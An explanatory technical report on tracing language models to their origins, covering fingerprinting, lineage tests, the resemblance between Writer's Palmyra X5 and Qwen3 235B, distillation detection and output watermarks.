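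The effect of quantization depends on how far the host reduces the precision. Wang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at full precision with quantized copies. Model Equality Testing, the rank-based test and AgentProv all accepted both 8-bit copies. At 4 bits, the first two tests rejected both copies, but AgentProv rejected only the Llama copy. Two models are too few for a general rule, but Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also found low power against 8-bit copies. The results from FLIPS also suggest that 4-bit weights change the answers more than 8-bit weights do.

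### Different answers at temperature zero

The same request often gets different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the answer should always be the same. Parikh cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3 235B produced 80 different answers.

Identical requests can get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. To save time, servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites Thinking Machines Lab for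 the finding that this effect of server load is a primary reason most endpoints appear to give varying answers.

When two tokens are nearly tied, the server may pick a different one on a repeat run. The model then generates the rest of the answer from different text, so a long answer can change completely. One-word answers have fewer tokens that can change, and in Bruckner's data about 90% of them stayed the same across repeated requests to one provider. Even so, *Stochastic CHAOS* cites tests in which a model's accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

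Raising the temperature doesn't remove the rounding problem. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities, which could affect answers at any temperature. According to Parikh, who cites that paper, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shift the most. The formula δ × *p* × (1 − *p*) predicts this, so rounding and system prompts both mainly affect answers whose probabilities aren't close to 0 or 1.

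Hosts can prevent the variation with software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may get slightly different answers, and its API returns a code called "system_fingerprint" to help them track changes on its servers. The seller supplies this code, as it does the model's name. A tester can measure the variation by sending each request several times to both the endpoint and the reference, even at a temperature of zero.

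## How fine-tuning changes the answers, and tracing a model to its base

Like system prompts and serving settings, fine-tuning changes a model's answers, but it does so by changing the model's weights. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, and many companies start from a model that someone else has published.

Fine-tuning often changes a model's answers enough that they fail a test for having the same distribution as its parent's, and Gao and colleagues found this even after light fine-tuning. But the answers often stay closer to the parent's than an unrelated model's would be. Cogito v2.1 671B, for example, was trained by its developer from a DeepSeek V3 base. In Bruckner's one-word tests, its three nearest neighbours were all DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. That is about twice the median distance between two halves of one model's answers, but well below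 the median of 0.463 between different models. A buyer who had paid for DeepSeek V3 could reject Cogito as a different model, and an investigator could still trace Cogito to its base.

### Mistaking a parent for its child

LLMmap was least accurate on Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, mainly because it confused the model with close relatives such as Smaug, a version that Abacus.AI fine-tuned. Pasquini and colleagues report the accuracy for Llama 3 70B as 84% in their text and 85.46% in a table. The table figure is an average over ten training runs of the classifier, with a standard deviation of 2.89 points, about twice the gap between the two figures. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the 84% probably comes from the single run used to record which models LLMmap confused.

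LLMmap recognised Smaug itself 91.9% of the time. Five other models on its list were also fine-tuned versions of listed models, and it identified each of them between 92% and 98% of the time. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the answers enough for LLMmap to tell most fine-tuned models from the models they were made from, provided it had examples of both. LLMmap was less reliable when its training data had no examples of the fine-tuned model. When Pasquini and colleagues added five newer models with relatives already in the database, LLMmap mostly erred by naming one of those relatives.

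The kind of fine-tuning also seems to matter. Pasquini and colleagues measured how far the LLMmap signatures of five versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned by other developers, were from the original's. They averaged each version's signature over 25 set-ups. The closest was an "abliterated" version, altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Its answers to most other questions were like the original's, and when told to act as a fitness assistant, it gave a similar made-up account of its training data. The furthest was UltraMedical, fine-tuned on medical text. Its answers named OpenAI as its developer, whereas those of the Llama models in these tests consistently named Meta or Llama, and its refusals were worded differently. LLMmap relies heavily on claimed identity and refusals, so this fairly specialised fine-tuning changed the answers it uses most.

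Pasquini and colleagues conclude that broad fine-tuning changes a model's fingerprint more than targeted changes do. That is plausible, but the five versions also differed in how much training they had received, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of fine-tuning from the effect of the amount.

### Assigning a model to its family

Bruckner tested whether one-word answers reveal a model's family by giving each model the family label of its nearest neighbour, using labels from developers' documentation. The assigned label was right for 59.5% of the 163 models that had at least one relative in the data, compared with 18.4% by chance.

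| Family | Models | Share of the family's models assigned to it | Share of assignments to it that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 21 | 90% | 70% |
| GLM | 12 | 83% | 100% |
| Mistral | 16 | 81% | 87% |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 75% | 46% |
| Qwen | 30 | 73% | 50% |
| Claude | 12 | 58% | 54% |
| Llama | 12 | 58% | 88% |
| Gemini | 11 | 55% | 43% |
| "Other" | 17 | 6% | 20% |

The 59.5% slightly understates the method's performance, because it includes 17 models labelled "other", which come from unrelated developers and which no method could recognise as a family. Without them, the share rises to about 66%. However, models in the same named family don't necessarily descend from the same base. Outsiders can't check whether two GPT models are alike because they share weights or because OpenAI trained both on similar data.

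Qwen's row shows why a nearest neighbour should be treated cautiously as evidence. About 44 models had a Qwen model as their nearest neighbour, but half of them were labelled as belonging to another family. Some of these may have an undocumented Qwen ancestor, while others may have learned to respond in similar ways.

Heavy fine-tuning can also hide a model's documented base. NVIDIA built Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 from Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models, at a distance of 0.303, than to those of any Llama model. Choosing the nearest neighbour would have identified the wrong base.

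### Queries optimised on the parent

Early lineage tests looked for unusual queries that only the parent and its descendants would answer in a particular way. The owner of a model picks a question and an unlikely answer, then uses the model's weights to search for a string of text *s* that maximises

*P*(chosen answer | question + *s*).

The search changes the string a few tokens at a time and keeps the changes that make the chosen answer more likely, so the result usually looks like gibberish. For example, the owner might find a string that makes the model answer "314" whenever someone asks it for a random three-digit number. A model that picked at random would give that answer about once in a thousand attempts, so a suspect that gives it repeatedly probably has similar weights.

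*TRAP* (2024) borrowed this search from attacks that make models comply with harmful requests. *ProFLingo* (2024) applied the same principle to copyright. The owner optimises a set of queries to make the parent give chosen answers, measures how often a suspect gives those answers, and compares that rate with the highest rate among unrelated models. The test worked on several fine-tuned models that other developers had published, and the paper concludes that evading it would be "exceedingly challenging".

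The outcome can depend on which unrelated models the owner includes for comparison. *ProFLingo* notes that two of its weaker results would have counted as clear matches if one other model had been left out. It also notes that Code Llama, a programming model reputedly based on Llama 2, had received more than 500 billion tokens of further training. It is unclear how much of Llama 2's response to a few odd strings should survive that much training.

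These methods need only text from the suspect model, but constructing the queries requires the parent's weights. A host can also spot a gibberish query more easily than an ordinary question. Later methods therefore returned to ordinary text and measured how similarly two models respond to it.

### Comparing the parent with unrelated models

A model that agrees with its suspected parent on 45% of prompts might be descended from it, or might be unrelated but trained on similar text. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) distinguishes these cases by measuring how often the model also agrees with "control" models that are not its ancestors.

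The tester sends the same *T* short, random prompts to every model and records only the first token of each answer. The prompts avoid obvious continuations such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model completes in the same way. The suspect's similarity to the parent is

μ = prompts on which both give the same token ÷ *T*,

and its similarity to control model *i*, μᵢ, is calculated in the same way. A *z*-test then checks whether μ is larger than μᵢ by more than chance would explain. In its usual form,

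*z* = (μ − μᵢ) ÷ √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*),

where *p* is the average of μ and μᵢ.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 450 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 390. Then *z* is 2.7, and a lead this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. If the closest control agreed on 430 prompts, *z* would be only 0.9 and the test would give no evidence of descent. With 10,000 prompts and the same rates of agreement, *z* would rise to 2.8.

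The parent has to beat every control. Running many tests makes a false result by chance more likely, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten p-values must be at most 0.05 ÷ 10, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. If there are several possible parents, the tester picks the one that agrees most with the suspect and compares it with all the others.

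Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share weights. One had 10 base models and 100 derived ones with 1 to 4 billion weights. The other had 57 base models and 383 derived ones, all with fewer than 1 billion. The test found 80% to 90% of the derivations, and 90% to 95% of those it reported were real.

The second figure depends on how many of the suspects really are derived, so it is not a false positive rate. Derived models made up most of both collections, so an investigator who tests mainly unrelated models should expect a larger share of accusations to be wrong. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones.

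The statistics protect only against chance agreement. Two medical models built independently might agree often because they learned from similar texts, and comparing them with general-purpose controls would make that agreement look suspicious. The test can also miss a real descendant if, unknown to the tester, one of the controls descends from the same parent, since that control will agree with the suspect almost as often as the parent does. Extensive fine-tuning can remove the similarity. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the suspect's developer had not tried to evade the test.

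Even a correct result doesn't show which model came first, because μ is the same in both directions. It also doesn't distinguish a parent from a sibling. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that fingerprints designed for text can fail to tell apart image-processing models that share a language model. For example, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B both contain Qwen2, although neither was made from the other.

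### Measuring how answers respond to small changes

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, argue that changes in a model's answers reveal more about its weights than the answers themselves. Their argument starts from one simple unit of a neural network, with input *x*, weight *w*, constant *k* and a curved function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*wx* + *k*).

The curve can flatten out large differences in *w*, so the output *y* may reveal little about the weight. The slope, which measures how fast the output changes with the input, is

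d*y*/d*x* = *w* × *f′*(*wx* + *k*),

and contains *w* as a direct factor. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the slope carries at least four times as much Fisher information about *w* as the output does. Fisher information measures how precisely an observer could estimate *w*. The proof covers a single unit with random input, so whether the advantage carries over to a whole language model is a question for experiments.

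Nobody can calculate slopes directly through an API that returns only text. Shao and colleagues' method, ZeroPrint, estimates them from small changes to the question, an approach called zeroth-order gradient estimation:

1. The tester starts with two requests to complete a piece of code, and makes four variants of each by replacing words with similar ones.
2. The suspect answers all ten requests 20 times, for a total of 200 queries.
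3. An embedding model turns every request and answer into a list of 768 numbers, and the tester averages the 20 answers to each request.
4. For each variant, the tester subtracts the original request's numbers from the variant's to get Δ*x*, and does the same with the answers to get Δ*y*.
5. A regression finds the table of slopes *J* that best fits Δ*y* ≈ *J*Δ*x*. The tester averages the tables for the two requests and correlates the result with the parent's.

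Each table has 768 × 768 (nearly 590,000) entries, but the tester has only four variants to estimate it from. A penalty on large values makes the regression solvable, but the table can only describe how the model responded to those four changes. Using 14 variants per request raised the AUC from 0.720 to 0.778 and tripled the number of queries.

Shao and colleagues compared ZeroPrint with other methods on LeafBench, a set of 149 model instances made from seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

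| Method | What it needs besides the suspect's text | AUC | Related models found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPrint | Nothing | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| TRAP | The parent's weights | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model Equality Testing | Nothing | 0.661 | 32.9% |
| LLMmap | Nothing | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| Sentence embeddings | Nothing | 0.581 | 28.2% |
| REEF | The suspect's internal activity | 0.896 | 63.4% |

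ZeroPrint was the best of the methods that use only text, but it missed nearly two thirds of related models at this threshold. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, 100 of which are related to the owner's. ZeroPrint would flag about 37 of those 100 and about 9 of the other 900. Roughly 80% of its flags would be correct, but a model it didn't flag could easily still be a descendant.

These rates are much lower than the 80% to 90% that Nikolić and colleagues reported, partly because LeafBench is harder. Besides fine-tuned models, it includes models with new system prompts, models merged from several sets of weights, and student models that learned from a teacher's outputs but don't share its weights, so the 36.6% detection rate covers more than fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues left the provenance test out of their comparison, so the two results don't show which method is better.

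### The case of Palmyra X5

The *Palmyra X5* product page from Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, presents the model as the company's own. In Bruckner's data, however, Palmyra X5 was 0.141 from Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba. This is almost exactly the median distance between two halves of one model's answers, and well below the usual distance for the same model at two different hosts. It is also about half the distance between Cogito and its nearest DeepSeek relative.

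Parikh found the same resemblance with 96 English questions. Apart from their own profiles, Palmyra and Qwen3 235B were each other's nearest match among the 94 candidates. Qwen3 235B matched Palmyra's answers better than the next candidate did by 2.3 nats per question. The median lead was 1.6 nats among the endpoints that matched their advertised model in Parikh's audit.

Two studies with different questions are unlikely to have found the same close pair by chance. But both accessed Palmyra X5 through OpenRouter, so they would share any error there.

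Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* records Writer's answers to standard questions. In it, Writer states that Palmyra X5 "is not dependent on or derived from any model". Writer also reports that the model has 456 billion weights, with about 50 billion active for each token, and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Qwen3 235B has 235 billion weights, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change that number. Stanford gave Writer a point for disclosing its answer about the model's origin, but didn't check the weights.

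The dates also rule out the simplest account, that the original Palmyra X5 was made from the Qwen model. Writer released Palmyra X5 on 28 April 2025, according to Amazon's *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window* (2025), but the "2507" in the Qwen model's name stands for July 2025. The two could still share an older ancestor, or Writer could have changed the model behind the name. AWS's documentation, *Writer Palmyra X5*, lists only version 1, with the April date, but this doesn't show what OpenRouter's endpoint was serving in 2026.

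Several explanations fit the resemblance, and each could be tested:

| Explanation | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|
| Palmyra X5 shares weights with a Qwen model | An independent comparison of the two sets of weights |
| OpenRouter's endpoint was serving Qwen under Palmyra's name | The same questions put to Palmyra X5 through Writer's own API and Amazon's |
| Both models learned from much of the same text, or one learned from the other's answers | Training records, and agreement on random prompts compared with other models trained on similar text |
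| Similar training after the main stage gave them the same habits | Answers from copies of both models saved before that stage |
| Text added to Palmyra's prompt changed its answers | Answers from both models under the same system prompt, if it replaces the added text |

Added text alone is the least convincing explanation. Palmyra X5's high input token count suggests that some text is being added, but system prompts normally move a model away from its stored profile. To explain the resemblance by itself, a prompt would have to move Palmyra's answers towards one particular Qwen model across dozens of questions. The added text is more likely to be hiding some of the resemblance than causing all of it.

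Similar training is harder to rule out. Writer says it used synthetic data from an in-house model. If that model was trained on Qwen's answers, Palmyra X5 could answer like Qwen without sharing any of its weights. But when models are trained separately on similar text, their answers seldom match as closely as two halves of one model's answers do. Shared weights, or an endpoint serving Qwen, would explain that closeness more easily.

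Repeating the questions through Writer and Amazon would be the easiest next step. If the resemblance disappeared, the problem would lie with OpenRouter's endpoint. If it remained, answers saved from Palmyra X5 before July 2025 would be especially useful. A close match between those answers and the July version of Qwen would suggest a common ancestor or common training data, whereas a match only in later answers would suggest that the model behind the name had changed. Token counts could show whether Palmyra X5 and Qwen use the same tokenizer, but they are weak evidence that the models are related.

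According to Writer's technical report, which Parikh cites, the company built a later model, Palmyra x6, on GLM-5.2. This shows that Writer sometimes builds on other developers' models, but it doesn't establish the origin of X5.

### Marks planted before release

An owner who expects such disputes can plant a watermark, a mark placed in a model so that the owner can detect it later. Pasquini and colleagues describe a method by Xu and colleagues in which the owner fine-tunes the model before release to give set answers to secret trigger queries. If a suspect model gives those answers, it probably contains the owner's weights. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of giving each answer, and the answers were independent, its chance of giving five in a row would be one in ten billion.

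A planted mark is therefore much easier to interpret than a general resemblance. Two developers' models might name the same favourite animal because they were trained on the same text, but the developers are unlikely to have taught them the same secret reply. The owner needs to show that the triggers existed before the dispute, since someone with enough queries could find odd answers in any model and claim to have planted them. Publishing a hash of the triggers and answers at release would show that they existed by then without revealing them. Russinovich and Salem also use hashes to verify ownership.

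Shao and colleagues point out that the extra training needed to plant a mark costs money and may slightly worsen the model. It also can't protect weights that are already public. Further fine-tuning may weaken the mark, and a host that learns a trigger can block it. An owner who planted no mark has to rely on whatever behavior derived models happen to inherit from the original.

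## Whether answers can show that a model was distilled from another

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, but a student model may get only text from its teacher. Anyone with access to the teacher's API can collect that text and train a model of any size or design on it. In a dispute, the teacher's owner may have no weights to compare and often starts by noticing that the two models give similar answers.

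### From similar answers to a teacher

Similar answers support the conclusion that a student model was trained on a teacher's outputs only if four conditions hold. The two models must be more alike than unrelated models usually are. Training on the teacher's outputs must be able to cause such a likeness, and other causes must be unlikely to produce it. The teacher's text must also have existed before the student's training ended, because similarity alone doesn't show which model was trained on the other's outputs.

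A tester can measure how alike two models are with the methods already described, and release dates often show which came first. Sun and colleagues also found that training on a model's outputs transfers its habits, and this may not take much text. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, 2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the outputs of three teachers in turn and could identify each teacher after only 32 examples.

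The weak premise is that nothing else would explain the likeness. At least four other explanations are common:

- People post chatbot answers on the public web, and developers collect web pages by the billion. The student may have learned from the teacher's text although its developer never queried the teacher.
- The two models may share a base model, as the previous section described, and owe their common habits to that.
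- A third model may have taught both. Researchers publish large collections of DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, for example, and two developers who download the same collection will end up with similar models.
- Both developers may have trained for the same goal. Two models trained to solve mathematics problems step by step will both write long solutions that check themselves, whoever wrote the examples.

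Similar answers are useful evidence that one model was distilled from another only if distilled models resemble their teachers much more often than other models do. Even then, if few of the tested models were distilled, most positive results could be wrong, as with tests for substituted models when substitution is rare.

A model calling itself by another model's name is also weak evidence of distillation. Many models did this in LLMmap's tests, but a sentence such as "I am ChatGPT" could have come from a web page, a public dataset or a teacher's API. The name doesn't show how much of the teacher's text the developer used, or even whose text it was, since a student can copy a false name from its teacher. A model that gives its correct name may still have been distilled, because its developer can teach it that name with extra examples.

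No test of a model's answers can show whether its developer had permission to distill another model. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on the outputs of its own model, R1, and published them. If a competitor had made them in the same way, the models would give the same answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and objects to its use by competitors who break the terms of service. Whether someone broke those terms depends on contracts, accounts and licences.

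### Comparing a student with its own earlier version

Rawat and colleagues try to rule out some of the rival explanations by comparing an earlier version of a model, called the reference, with a later version. If the later version is better at predicting one particular teacher's text, that teacher may have supplied the training data.

The tester first gives each candidate teacher the same questions and keeps its answers. The student and the reference then both read each answer, and the tester records their loss, the average surprisal per token. For an answer *y* to question *x*, the score is

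score = loss of the reference on *y* − loss of the student on *y*.

Suppose a student has a loss of 0.80 on teacher A's answers and 0.50 on teacher B's, while the reference model has losses of 1.00 and 0.55. The student's loss is lower than the reference model's by 0.20 on A's answers but by only 0.05 on B's, so A is the more likely teacher. The student may have a lower loss on B's answers than on A's simply because B's are easier to predict.

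To test this, Rawat and colleagues trained four small models on about 1,000 answers each from Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-OSS-120B, using two collections of mostly mathematical questions. This gave 24 student models, and they kept the 19 that were better at mathematics than before training. They then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates, using questions that had not appeared in the student's training.

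| Method | Taught by Llama 3.3 70B | Taught by Qwen3 8B | Taught by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in word sequences | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Similarity of meaning (embeddings) | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Student's loss alone | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Student's loss compared with the reference's | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Direct comparisons of the answers worked for only one teacher, which suggests that resemblance alone is weak evidence for accusing someone of distillation. The reference-based score also identified every teacher when the test questions were about programming instead of mathematics.

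Accuracy depends on the choice of reference. When GPT-OSS-120B had taught Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, accuracy fell from 100% to zero if the reference was a base model that Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. The comparison then includes everything Meta taught the model during that training, which probably hides the effect of the new teacher. Unusual instructions to the teacher also caused mistakes. When Rawat and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer in a special format, they identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. They identified the teacher of a third student by showing each candidate a few of that student's answers before asking it the questions.

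They also tested seven published models known to be distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Six are DeepSeek's own, and the seventh, s1.1-32B, came from a research group. R1 ranked first among ten candidates for all seven.

That success depended on having R1's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they identified the teacher in none of the seven cases. R1's responses to one set of questions averaged 5,086 words with the reasoning and 284 without it, so the final answers were less than 6% of the text the students could have learned from. Many companies hide their models' reasoning or publish only summaries, so an outsider who suspects that a student learned from such a model will often lack the text needed for this test.

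The method also requires unusual access to the suspect model. The paper's introduction calls the method black-box, but the method section assumes access to the models' token scores. To calculate a loss, the tester needs the probability that the suspect assigns to every token of a text another model wrote, and many APIs withhold these probabilities. The tester also needs them from the reference model, so a company that has never published an earlier version of its model is hard to test.

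### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

Those tests assumed that the true teacher was on the list. In a real dispute, the first question is whether any candidate was the suspect's teacher. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues use the gap between the two highest average scores, since a true teacher should lead by a wide margin. They report distillation only if the gap is significantly above a threshold on both sets of questions and both sets point to the same teacher.

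The threshold was set in two ways to test how well it carries over to new cases. One used every student except the one under test, and the other left out every student of the same teacher. Another test removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, so any detection was false.

| True teacher | Students detected | False detections, new student | False detections, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
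| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

The size of the gap depends mostly on the teacher. Llama 3.3 70B writes no separate reasoning, and its students showed such a small gap that the test missed six of the seven. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them makes the test misidentify the teacher in other cases. The test detected six of the seven published models, and it identified no wrong teacher when R1 was left off the list of candidate teachers. However, R1 was the teacher in every case used to set the threshold.

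The "innocent" cases in the table were all students whose teacher Rawat and colleagues had taken off the list. None was trained without a teacher, so the false-alarm rate for an independent developer is still unknown.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues applied their method to three models whose training history is disputed or undisclosed. The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Alibaba had released a preview version in November 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. When they used the preview as the reference, R1 ranked first by a large margin on both sets of questions.

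The preview is a good reference because the subtraction cancels whatever both versions learned from a shared base model or from older web pages, which removes two of the rival explanations. The subtraction doesn't cancel the effect of R1 text that appeared on the web after the preview, or of a public collection of R1's solutions. Alibaba's developers could therefore have used R1's text without sending R1 a question. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone could have generated such text on their own computers.

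OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top as possible teachers of DeepSeek-R1 itself, but the reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much smaller and older. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models had no suitable earlier version to use as a reference, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL from 2019. With that reference, R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers.

A shared influence from OpenAI's o1 would explain the GPT-OSS result at least as well as OpenAI having trained on the outputs of Chinese models. If o1 influenced R1 and the QwQ preview, and OpenAI used o1 to train GPT-OSS, then GPT-OSS would be good at predicting R1's text even if OpenAI had never trained on that text. The scores ranked o1 low, but OpenAI shows only summaries of o1's reasoning, which lowers its score. Rawat and colleagues call these findings preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI,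 which helped fund the research and has an interest in two of the three cases.

Rawat and colleagues also looked for o1's influence using unusual characters, such as typographic bullets, which o1 and its successor o3 use more often than other models. They wrote each o1 answer in two forms, one with the original characters and one with each unusual character replaced by a code made of ordinary ones, such as "\u2022" for a bullet. A student of o1 should have learned to predict the original characters, so replacing them should raise its loss more than the reference's.

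Four models that the researchers had trained on o1's outputs showed gaps of 0.057 to 0.073. Nine comparison models, which they did not expect to have learned from o1, had gaps of −0.073 to 0.037. The gap was 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1 and between 0.32 and 0.83 for GPT-OSS-120B, depending on the reference.

These large gaps are hard to interpret because the references were mostly far older than the models, whereas each of the four students was compared with its own starting point. A newer model will also have been trained on more text with such characters, from many sources. One comparison model moved as far in the opposite direction as any o1 student did in the expected one, so the measure varies a good deal for reasons unrelated to o1. Rawat and colleagues treat the measure as a cue that needs other evidence to support it.

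### Training models with and without the teacher

Another way to find out how much resemblance to expect is to train shadow models, which are stand-ins for the suspect whose training data is known. In *Poster*, a preliminary study for a security conference, Chen and Du (2026) trained 50 models on a teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers from a public dataset. If the suspect is like the first group and unlike the second, it probably learned from the teacher.

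The teacher was Qwen2.5 7B, and the suspects and shadow models all started from Llama 3.2 3B. For each of 500 questions, every model read the teacher's reasoning, and Chen and Du recorded the average log-probability it gave to the teacher's tokens. They then calculated

λ = log[probability of the suspect's value among distilled models ÷ probability of it among independent models],

using a normal distribution for each group.

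In an invented example, the distilled models average −0.8 on one question and the independent models −1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a suspect model with a value of −0.85, λ = (0.15² − 0.05²) ÷ (2 × 0.2²) = 0.25, which corresponds to odds of 1.3 to 1 in favour of distillation. One question therefore provides very little evidence, but the sum Λ over 500 questions can be decisive.

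In the experiment, a threshold that gave 5% false alarms caught fewer than 10% of the distilled cases when the test used single questions. With the sum, the distilled and independent groups didn't overlap, and the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one.

To turn Λ into a p-value, Chen and Du count how many of the *M* independent shadow models score at least as high as the suspect:

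*p* = (1 + number of independent models at or above the suspect) ÷ (*M* + 1).

With 50 models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the reported true positive rate of 1.0 at a significance level of 0.02 is the best result an experiment of this size could give. A p-value of 0.001 would take 999 independent models, each trained from the same base as the suspect. Training that many models is affordable at 3 billion weights each but not at several hundred billion.

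Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training lowered the students' scores, and the drop was larger when a different model did the paraphrasing. The test still flagged these students at the 5% level, although their scores were between those of the two groups. Using shadow models trained on paraphrased text separated the groups again, but an investigator would have to guess that the suspect's developer had paraphrased the reasoning.

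Two assumptions limit what the test could show in a dispute. The first is that the test's questions were in the suspect's training data. Chen and Du imagine that the teacher's owner takes these questions from its logs of the suspect company's queries. An owner with such logs already has strong evidence that the company collected its answers, and the test would add evidence that the company trained on them.

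Second, the independent shadow models learned from the dataset's reference answers, so they don't represent models trained on the outputs of another company's reasoning model or on a public collection of solutions. A low p-value rules out the kind of training the shadow models received, but a suspect trained on a third model's outputs might also resemble the alleged teacher more than the shadow models do.

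Two of the three measurements that Chen and Du tried need token probabilities from the suspect model. The third only checks whether the suspect's most likely next token matches the teacher's, and they classify it as possible with text alone. However, the API would have to let the tester supply the start of an answer and request the next token. Testing 500 reasoning texts of 200 tokens each would take 100,000 requests, one for each token.

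### Watermarks that pass from teacher to student

A teacher model's owner can avoid most of these difficulties by watermarking the model's outputs before anyone collects them. The marks described earlier are in the weights of a model that the owner releases, but the owner can look for an output watermark in a model that someone else has trained on the text.

A watermarking server picks each token using numbers calculated from a secret key and the last few tokens, called the window, instead of random numbers. The text reads normally and the choices look random to anyone without the key, but the owner can use the key to check whether a text contains more of the favoured tokens than chance would produce. A student model trained on enough of this text becomes slightly more likely to produce the same tokens, and researchers call such a watermark "radioactive".

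In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) describe the only earlier detector they know of that works from the suspect's text alone. It finds places where the suspect repeats a window from the teacher's text and counts how often a favoured token follows. Such repeats are common when the window is one token long but much rarer at three tokens, so the detector then has little to count.

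Chang and colleagues found a second trace by comparing the weights of two student models. The students had the same starting point, questions and teacher, but only one learned from watermarked text. Most of the change in their weights was the same, because both had learned the task. The rest was specific to the watermark's key. Moving the weights a short way in the key-specific direction removed the watermark signal, but the signal survived much larger changes in the task direction. Chang and colleagues call the region where it survives a basin.

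An outsider can't see a suspect's weights, so Chang and colleagues estimate the direction from text, using a small model of their own as a probe:

1. The tester asks the suspect about 1,900 questions and calculates how the probe's weights would have to change to make the answers more likely. The average of these changes is a long list of numbers, called a gradient.
2. The teacher answers other questions under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers. The tester calculates a gradient for each key.
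3. The tester removes the 100 directions in which ordinary models vary most, because these reflect the task and the style of the answers.
4. The tester compares what is left of the suspect's gradient with what is left for each key, and ranks the 1,000 keys by similarity.

If the suspect model never learned from text with the real key, that key is no different from the decoys and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The test therefore has a known false-alarm rate without assuming how similar independent models usually are.

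Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students of 24 kinds for each window length, with between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. Each learned from 1,900 solutions to mathematics problems. The following shares were detected at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%:

| Window | New test, 1% | New test, 0.1% | Earlier test, 1% | Earlier test, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 86% | 79% | 52% | 29% |
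| 2 tokens | 78% | 66% | 29% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 65% | 45% | 7% | 1% |

Many of the students that the test missed were small models that had learned little mathematics. Chang and colleagues conclude that a developer can escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy, but their own results include an exception. Students made from Qwen3 8B Base with a three-token window solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the test detected only 24% of these students at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

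Mixed training data weakens the watermark test. With a three-token window and a 1% false-alarm rate, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text carried the watermark. The detection rate passed 90% once the share reached 75%. A developer who collects answers from several teacher models could therefore have too little marked text from any one of them for the test to detect.

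Detection also depends on the subject of the questions, so a negative result on one subject is little evidence of what the test would find on another. With a one-token window and a 1% false-alarm rate, the test detected all the students when it used questions from the collection they had trained on. It detected 74% with other competition mathematics, 14% with school mathematics, 5% with programming and 1% with general chat.

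Some kinds of further training remove the signal from the text, as these results for a one-token window and a 1% false-alarm rate show:

| Further training on unmarked data | Change in mathematics score | New test | Earlier test | Test with the weights and the original training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | +4.8 points | 1% | 15% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics | +7.0 points | 16% | 34% | 97% |
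| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | +2.4 points | 100% | 42% | 100% |

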